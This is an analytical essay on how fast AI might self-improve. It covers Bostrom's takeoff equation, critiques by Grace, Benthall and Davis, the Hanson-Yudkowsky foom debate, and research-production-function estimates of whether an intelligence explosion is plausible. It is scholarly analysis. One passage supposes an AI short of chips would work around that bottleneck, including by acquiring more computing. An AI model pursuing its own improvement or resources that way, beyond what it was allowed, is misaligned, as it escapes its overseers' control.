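Bostrom expects effort to rise throughout the takeoff. A machine that reaches human level will attract money and researchers, especially if its success comes as a surprise. After crossover, the machine adds more and more effort of its own.

Recalcitrance is harder to predict. The easiest improvements usually come first, which raises recalcitrance, but some improvements make later ones easier. Bostrom compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, which starts easily with the corners and edges, gets harder in the middle, and becomes easy again when few pieces remain.

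He gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low for a machine at about human level:

- **A missing insight.** If one key idea holds up the whole field, finding it could take a system from well below human level to well above it in a single step.
- **Unread content.** Bostrom imagines a system that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at the speed of TextRunner, a University of Washington program that worked through 500 million web pages. Within weeks it could master everything in the Library of Congress.
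- **Hardware for sale.** A project whose system runs on a personal computer could buy thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars.

He calls resources that are already available in this way an overhang. Organizations, by contrast, have high recalcitrance. People put enormous effort into improving them, yet humanity's total capacity grows by perhaps a couple of percent a year. Organizations run by humans must also work at human speed, so Bostrom doubts that even radical reform could produce anything faster than a slow takeoff.

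Grace found the case for overhangs weak. She asked why a machine that could read so fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and why its builders would have left cheap, useful hardware unbought. Her point about reading has since held for language models, which developers train on much of the public web from the start. Bostrom had partly anticipated her point about hardware, writing that the first human-level system might come from a large project already using expensive supercomputers, which nobody could cheaply multiply by a thousand. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely, but he could not exclude a slow one.

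### Solving the equation

With constant effort and constant recalcitrance, intelligence rises by the same amount every year. The more interesting case is a system well past crossover, where nearly all the effort comes from the system itself. Suppose effort is proportional to intelligence, O = cI, and recalcitrance follows a power of intelligence, R = kI^q. Then:

dI/dt = (c/k) I^(1−q)

The constants c and k set the pace, and the exponent q sets the shape of the curve. Improvement gets harder as the system gets smarter if q is positive, and easier if q is negative. Every system in the table starts at I = 1, with c/k set to 1 per year.

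| q | When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Intelligence after t years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | halves | 1/(1 − t) | infinite after one year |
| 0 | stays the same | e^t | about 22,000 |
| 1/2 | rises by 41% | (1 + t/2)² | 36 |
| 1 | doubles | 1 + t | 11 |

In the top row, intelligence reaches 2 after six months, 4 after another three, and 8 after another month and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a year. With q = 0, every doubling takes about eight months. With q = 1, successive doublings take one year, two years and four years. The growing difficulty cancels out the system's growing ability, so it progresses no faster than a fixed staff would against fixed recalcitrance.

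Small changes in q around 0 greatly affect the result. At q = 0.1 the system reaches 1,024 after ten years, less than a twentieth of the figure for q = 0, and at q = −0.1 it reaches infinity at exactly ten years. Predicting an explosion from this equation therefore requires knowing q quite precisely and expecting it to hold over an enormous range of intelligence.

Ben Hoffman solves the same cases in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, and adds a system that writes its own software but has to trade to earn money for hardware. If doubling both software and hardware exactly doubles the system's intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially. If doubling both more than doubles its intelligence, its intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time, and if doubling both less than doubles it, growth is slower than exponential. Hoffman includes trade because self-improvement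 gives a project a compounding lead only if it is the fastest way to improve. If a system gains more by trading, its progress depends on the rest of the economy.

### Bostrom's 18-month singularity

Bostrom works through two examples in a box at the end of the chapter. In the simpler one, recalcitrance is constant and the system uses all its intelligence to improve itself, so its intelligence grows exponentially, as in the second row of the table.

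The other example starts before crossover. Outside effort is constant at c, and the system doubles in capacity every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of chips and software combined. Steady effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so Bostrom sets R = 1/I. At crossover the system's own effort equals c, and from then on:

dI/dt = (c + I)I

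He reports that the next doubling takes 7.5 months, that a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months, and that intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. The arithmetic is easy to check. Let x be intelligence as a multiple of its level at crossover, and t the number of months since then. The solution is:

x/(1 + x) = ½ × 2^(t/18)

The left side stays below 1 for any finite x, while the right side reaches 1 when t = 18. Setting x = 2 gives 7.5 months, and x = 1,000 gives 17.97 months, so Bostrom's 17.9 is slightly early. The singularity comes at 18 months because the doubling time before crossover is 18 months, and this model always reaches infinity one such doubling time after crossover.

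The result assumes that outside effort stays constant, that the system spends all its capacity on improving itself, and that one unit of its intelligence supplies one unit of effort. The most important assumption is that recalcitrance keeps falling as 1/I after crossover. If recalcitrance instead stayed at its crossover level, a thousandfold gain would take about 13.5 years. If it rose in proportion to intelligence, the same gain would take more than 2,100 years.

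Bostrom justifies the fall in recalcitrance by pointing to past progress in computing, but he acknowledges in an endnote that the chip industry also received growing investment and more workers. Chips would have improved more slowly without that extra effort, though he suggests that counting software advances as well may make the 18-month figure more plausible. According to a summary of *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues the opposite, that better hardware has brought diminishing returns in intelligence and recalcitrance has been rising. Bostrom did not expect the curve to reach infinity, since physical limits would intervene. In making this point, he mistakenly refers to "the assumption that recalcitrance is constant", although it falls in this example.

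### Grace's ten steps

The equation does not specify how effort and recalcitrance will change, so the case for a fast or moderate takeoff needs other premises. Grace set them out in ten steps, including some assumptions that the chapter does not state but the argument seems to depend on.

| Step | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Growth in intelligence equals applied effort divided by recalcitrance | The equation, true by definition |
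| 2 | Recalcitrance probably falls or holds steady when AI reaches human level | Bostrom's case for overhangs and missing insights |
| 3 | Applied effort rises after human level | Bostrom's case about investment and feedback |
| 4 | The ratio of effort to recalcitrance stays similarly high for a while before crossover | Grace cites no passage |
| 5 | A high ratio before crossover brings explosive growth, or else crossover is close | Grace cites no passage |
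| 6 | AI goes from human level to crossover within minutes to years | Steps 1 to 5 |
| 7 | After crossover, effort climbs ever faster as the system's capacity grows | Bostrom's account of crossover |
| 8 | Recalcitrance does not grow much between crossover and superintelligence | Grace cites no passage |
| 9 | AI goes from crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years | Steps 7 and 8 |
| 10 | Human-level AI probably becomes superintelligent within minutes to years | Steps 6 and 9 |

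The equation supplies only step 1 of the argument. Grace did not think the argument held, and considered step 5 the most controversial. More people and money could make a project grow quickly without bringing it near crossover, the point where it contributes more to its own progress than the rest of the world does. Effort on many technologies increases all the time without their projects reaching crossover.

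Step 9 also has a gap. If recalcitrance stays constant after crossover, steps 7 and 8 hold, but at Bostrom's starting pace a thousandfold gain still takes more than thirteen years. A takeoff of "minutes to years" also requires a fast pace at crossover or falling recalcitrance. Bostrom says that doubling times of seconds are possible in some scenarios and that recalcitrance might stay low for some distance past crossover, but he doesn't show that either is likely.

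### Is the equation circular?

Sebastian Benthall, who wanted a formal treatment of AI risk, looked up every reference to optimization power in the book's index and found no definition he could use. In *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), he wrote that Bostrom comes closest to defining it when he relates it to recalcitrance and the rate of change. Benthall called this "an empty definition" because those terms are just as vague.

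Bostrom defines optimization power as design effort weighted by quality, but he gives no way to measure the quality. The only way he offers to measure recalcitrance is to divide the effort by the improvement it produced, so any set of observations will fit the equation. For instance, Grace found that government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980 with surprisingly little effect on measures of progress. This could be taken as evidence that effort matters less than Bostrom thinks, but under the equation it implies only that recalcitrance rose when the funding did.

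Like Bostrom's equation, the formula for electrical resistance, voltage divided by current, is true by definition. It is useful because physicists discovered that many materials keep nearly the same resistance over a wide range of voltages. Bostrom's equation could become useful in the same way if someone measured effort and intelligence separately and found a stable pattern in their ratio.

To apply the equation, we would first need a scale for intelligence, because recalcitrance depends on the scale we choose. Suppose a system's intelligence grows exponentially under constant recalcitrance. If we record the logarithm of its intelligence instead, the growth is linear. The system's effort is still growing exponentially, so its recalcitrance must be too. Hoffman avoids this ambiguity by assuming that intelligence and effort share a unit, so that a system's intelligence is the amount of effort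 it can supply. This fixes the scale if we can measure effort.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related complaint in a review, writing that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single well-defined value. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that the equations are a toy model, which Bostrom describes as "intended for illustration only", and that the argument does not need a single number for intelligence. One can ask instead whether a system's programming ability will help it become a better programmer, whether those gains will speed up or stall, and whether its other abilities will improve too.

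The reply is fair to Bostrom, who calls the original equation "merely qualitative" immediately after introducing it. It also means that the 18-month singularity is not evidence of how long a takeoff would last. The remaining claim is that feedback after crossover makes growth faster than it would otherwise be. This is plausible but compatible with a takeoff lasting a century. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, thought that settling the matter would require a rigorous account of what intelligence is and how far anyone can improve it, and warned that such an account might not be forthcoming.

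### Why the bits measure does not fit the numerator

Yudkowsky's measure in bits doesn't quantify Bostrom's numerator, because it measures a result already achieved, while the numerator is effort per unit of time, regardless of the result.

Suppose two equally skilled teams each spend a year improving a different system. Random changes would match the first team's result once in a million tries, which is about 20 bits. The second team's system is harder to improve, and random changes would match that team's result once in a thousand tries, or about 10 bits. In Bostrom's terms, the teams applied equal effort but met different recalcitrance. If we use their bits as the numerator of his equation, dividing by recalcitrance counts the difficulty twice, because it already lowered the second team's bits. A team that worked all year and improved nothing could score close to zero bits despite its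 effort.

Dividing the bits by the time taken gives a rate, but it doesn't measure effort per unit of time. Suppose a lab improves a program by trying random changes and keeping the best. It tests 1,024 changes in January and 2,048 in February, starting from the same program each month. Its effort doubles, but its average score rises only from 10.8 bits to 11.8, or about 9%. In blind search, the number of bits grows roughly with the logarithm of effort.

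The measure has more in common with Bostrom's I. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky describes a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets in a large search space, including the space of possible designs. This ability is a property of the system, and it could in principle rise during a takeoff. Converting it into applied effort would still require knowing how much design work a system that can hit a 40-bit target does in a day.

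## Whether effort outruns difficulty: the dispute over an intelligence explosion

Under Bostrom's equation, an intelligence explosion occurs only if effort grows faster than recalcitrance. Yudkowsky and Hanson had already argued over whether it would, in 2008, on a blog they shared. MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very rapidly.

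### Folding the graph

In his June 2008 post *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky distinguished optimizers from the things they produce. Cats and butterflies, for example, don't redesign the natural selection that produced them. Scientists build on earlier science, but their brains are much like those of the first farmers. He pictured each optimizer as working at a roughly constant rate for a very long time, while its products improved faster and faster because one good design often opens the way to others. A few innovations, such as sex and science, improved the optimizer itself, and progress sped up after each one.

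An AI that could rewrite its own code would be both optimizer and product. Yudkowsky described this as taking history's graph of optimization power going in against optimized product coming out, and folding it in on itself. He later gave Hanson a simpler analogy. A laborer who pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed covers the same distance every minute, but if the wheelbarrow's speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered, that distance grows exponentially.

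The wheelbarrow example is Bostrom's equation with constant recalcitrance, and it leaves open how long each doubling takes. Yudkowsky made the bolder claim that any reasonable curve fitted to the past becomes either flat or explosive once improvements feed back into the system making them, so a smooth takeoff would require the curve to fall in a narrow range. The algebra partly supports this claim, because growth is exactly exponential only if recalcitrance is constant. But growth can look smooth for a long time when recalcitrance is nearly constant. If recalcitrance rises only as the tenth root of intelligence, growth is neither flat nor sudden.

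### Hanson's objections

Hanson answered the same day in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*. He took Yudkowsky to mean that new optimizers matter most, followed by improvements to existing optimizers and then ordinary inventions. History didn't seem to fit this ranking. Hanson considered five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first multicellular animals, and counted perhaps two as improvements to an optimizer and none as a new one. More recently, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry changed growth rates by similar amounts, though the ranking would put the arrival of humans far ahead. He added that a system able to redesign itself might still lack the wisdom to do it usefully.

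Yudkowsky replied in November, in *Observing Optimization*, that growth in population or production is a poor guide to how fast designs improve. A new kind of wolf that burns 10% more energy but hunts 20% better can displace the old kind, even though the same prey then support fewer wolves. He wanted to know how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, which fossils barely show. He also denied holding the ranking. He argued that an ordinary invention could have a huge effect if it opened up a large new region of possible designs, and that improvements to evolution itself are rare because evolution cannot favor a change that helps only a thousand generations later.

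This keeps the fossil record from counting against the theory, but it also removes much of the evidence that might have supported it. Hanson asked what data Yudkowsky could connect his concepts to instead. Yudkowsky said he needed a close fit to data only for precise forecasts, such as a doubling time, not for easy questions, such as whether the curves fall in the narrow range that allows a smooth takeoff. The question about the curves does not look easy, since the answer depends on their shape, which neither man had measured.

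They also disagreed about which concepts to use. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson argued for concepts from the economics of innovation and growth, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. Yudkowsky objected that grouping self-improving AI with farming and industry nearly assumes the conclusion. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it killed other people, or from knowing what its poison does to nerves and muscles. He argued that only the second kind of reasoning works for something without precedent.

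Hanson compared self-improving AI to the work of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting", and titled a later post *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. Engelbart's tools helped with parts of his team's work, but people still did the thinking, so the example is good evidence about partial automation and weaker evidence about an AI that does all the research.

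### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the dispute as a question about returns on investment: how much additional thought does a system gain by using thought to improve its own thinking?

Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k, and the reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Delays matter for AI as well, since a system that can improve by editing software gets its returns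 much sooner than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky set out three positions:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing. If 1,024 units of work return log₂ 1,024 = 10 units, reinvesting those 10 raises the return only to 10.01.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy has reinvested its discoveries for decades and grown roughly exponentially. AI gradually raises the growth rate, and no single system matters much next to billions of people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
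- **Explosion (k far above 1).** People have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains. An AI could, and its growth should be much steeper.

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence against the idea that an intelligence explosion would fizzle out. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so selection did not need exponentially more time for each gain. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" and gave a longer one. Even if the argument holds for evolution, engineers search for improvements differently, and the effort they need for each gain could rise faster or slower. Yudkowsky asked both sides to write down their curves of return on investment so that historical data could rule some out.

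### How much effort, and how much resistance

Bostrom's argument lacks those curves. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* in Grace's reading group complained that the chapter doesn't indicate how much effort will grow or where crossover lies, even though one of the two would have to be unusual for a single project to overtake the world. Crossover can be far off, as Grace's Google example showed, because a tool used for a small part of the work barely speeds up the whole.

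AI tools now do far more for their makers, but speeding up one part of the work still speeds up the whole by less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at a leading AI company about 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labor, better algorithms also depend on computing power for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

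Outsiders have trouble checking such figures. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed publishing how much of its research and development AI performs. This would come close to tracking crossover, although it would measure AI's share of the work rather than its share of the progress.

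Faster progress doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own development either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. But the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which could explain it even if AI systems contributed nothing to the research.

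Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, concentrated on recalcitrance. He wrote that Bostrom does not mention that it might rise with intelligence, which overlooks the jigsaw comparison, but he did work out what would follow. Let both effort and recalcitrance rise in a straight line:

dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d)

Here aI is the system's own effort and b is everyone else's, while c and d determine recalcitrance. As I grows, b and d become negligible and the growth rate approaches a/c. Intelligence then grows by the same amount each year, so Benthall concluded that there would be no explosion.

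Linear growth can still be fast. If a/c were one human-level mind's worth of intelligence per week, the system would pass a hundred times human level in two years. Recalcitrance also may not rise in proportion to intelligence. Benthall expects it to rise because systems make the easy discoveries first, which is plausible but doesn't determine how steep the rise is. If recalcitrance rose with the square root of intelligence, growth would keep speeding up.

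His second argument is that a system can't do much to improve its own predictions. He considers an agent that reasons by Bayes' theorem and lists four ways it could improve. It could calculate more accurately, but only until it makes no errors. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could change its prior, meaning its expectations before seeing any data, but not intelligently, because by definition nothing it learns bears on them. And it could gather better data, but that depends on the outside world.

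The programs of 2017 were nowhere near any hard limit set by their hardware, because developers have since cut the computing needed for a given capability several-fold a year. The point about priors holds within a single Bayesian calculation, but an AI doing research can design a successor with different built-in expectations and test it. Human researchers did something similar in 2017 and 2018, when they replaced an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer. That change made a huge difference, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Benthall's point about data is harder to answer, because experiments take time and equipment however clever the experimenter is. He conceded that his case was not decisive.

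### The research production function

Economists describe research with an equation that separates the effect of more researchers from the effect of past discoveries:

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^φ

For AI, A can stand for software efficiency, so doubling A halves the computing needed for the same job. This gives progress a natural unit, which Bostrom's "intelligence" lacked. L is research labor. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work; at λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers produce about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if new ones get harder as the easy ones run out.

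While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt ∝ A^(λ+φ)

Growth runs away only if λ + φ is greater than 1. In terms of Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance then falls as the system improves.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses r, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In steady growth r equals λ/(1 − φ), so for φ below 1, r exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ does. In the table, the first doubling of efficiency always takes one year.

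| λ | φ | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | takes 15% longer | 20 years |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | takes the same time | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | takes 13% less time | 5.8 years |

The last row reaches infinity after 7.7 years, at least in theory. But being above the threshold doesn't make a takeoff fast, so a forecast needs the starting pace as well as r. If the first doubling took a month, the same 1,024-fold gain would take about six months in the last row and 20 months in the first, so even the "fizzle" would be startlingly fast.

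### What the estimates imply

The numerator of r is the easier part to estimate. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a statistical model to place AI systems and benchmarks on a single scale, even when no two systems took the same tests. The research institute Epoch AI combines this scale with data on training to estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. In a 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues found a yearly factor of about three for 2012 to 2023, counting only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

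MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range, 16× to 60× per year. It fits a line through the most efficient models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly later models reduced the computing needed to match an existing capability. A commenter objected that the result depends on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of computing to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter expected that excluding those models would give results close to the earlier ones.

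The denominator, growth in research inputs, is harder to observe. Suppose that inputs grow as fast as the computing used in the largest training runs, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, puts at about 4.5 times a year. The estimates then give:

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 0.7 |
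| Epoch AI | 6× | 1.2 |
| MIRI, low end | 16× | 1.8 |
| MIRI, high end | 60× | 2.7 |

Two of the best-known estimates therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Slower growth in inputs would raise every figure in the last column.

Such figures may also be too high, because some new methods save little computing in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Developers have been enlarging their runs every year, which makes these methods look better than they would on fixed hardware. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. At the 2025 scale, however, the gain is only 2.5-fold.

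Davidson thinks the bias is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure progress. In this example it lowers r by about a quarter. That would hardly matter if r were 2.7, but it would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to make the correction.

### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities, but he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because researchers need computing power to find out which algorithms work. The first claim suggests that software can improve a great deal without larger training runs, which would favor an intelligence explosion, while the second suggests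 that a growing population of AI researchers might have to wait for chips, which would slow one.

Suppose the production function gives labor and experimental computing equal weight, so that research input is the square root of their product. If computing is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input by only 41%, and the condition for runaway growth becomes λ/2 + φ > 1. In the first table's explosive case, where both exponents are 0.6, the sum is now only 0.9, so growth slows down.

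*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in computing. It studies the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete. Because time horizons and computing both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that a slowdown in computing would also slow the growth of time horizons. But the model assumes that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion, so its results aren't evidence against such an explosion. Computing and software improved together over that period, so the record doesn't show how software would progress if computing stopped growing.

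*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more optimistic about growth, estimating that AI research effort rises about 25-fold a year while human research effort rises by less than 5%. Much of the 25-fold figure depends on hardware. A factor of 2.5 comes from more chips to run models on, and the remaining factor of 10 comes from efficiency gains that the authors attribute to both larger training runs and better algorithms. If hardware were held fixed, their figures would leave roughly a threefold annual rise, or ninefold with their rough estimate for improvements made after pretraining. Either rate would still far exceed the growth of human research effort, at least until returns diminished.

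Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a rational agent looks for ways around bottlenecks of any kind. Unlike a pile of uranium, which does nothing about the rod that damps its reaction, an AI short of chips could design experiments that need less computing or buy more of it. This is a good reason not to treat today's need for computing as fixed, but how far it can fall is an empirical question.

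### Thorstad and Kapoor on what could slow things down

Thorstad's argument that better hardware has brought diminishing returns in intelligence is a serious challenge to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but returns would have to diminish steeply to prevent one. In the explosive row of the first table, φ is 0.6, so a fixed staff would find each further percentage gain harder than the last, but growth still runs away because the staff is growing too.

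An explosion also doesn't require each AI to become much cleverer at first. More efficient software lets more copies run on the same chips, and evidence about how much smarter one system gets with better hardware doesn't settle what a larger workforce can do. Thorstad's side can reply that extra workers may add very little. In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one. If research is like that, or if the copies spend their time waiting for experiments, λ is close to zero, and there is no explosion unless φ is about 1 or more.

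In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI could transform society, but expect the pace of that change to be limited more by how fast people and organizations adapt than by how fast capabilities improve. They reject the view that superintelligence would simply remove these bottlenecks, and say better evidence is needed on the prospects of recursive self-improvement, among other questions.

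Their argument is strongest for what happens outside AI companies. A hospital or a court may take years to adopt an existing system, however good it is. An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research much sooner, so slow adoption elsewhere need not hold back the growth of A. Slow adoption could still do so indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for chips or by delaying data center construction.

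*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which appeared a year and a half earlier, agrees that institutions would lag behind, and treats the lag as a danger. It describes a scenario in which the events of a century are compressed into a decade, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy later wrote that he believed the United States would have taken a much riskier course if it had had to decide in 24 hours. The paper urges governments to start designing institutions for such decisions now. Kapoor and colleagues also call for serious institutional reform, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defense against the risks of AI.
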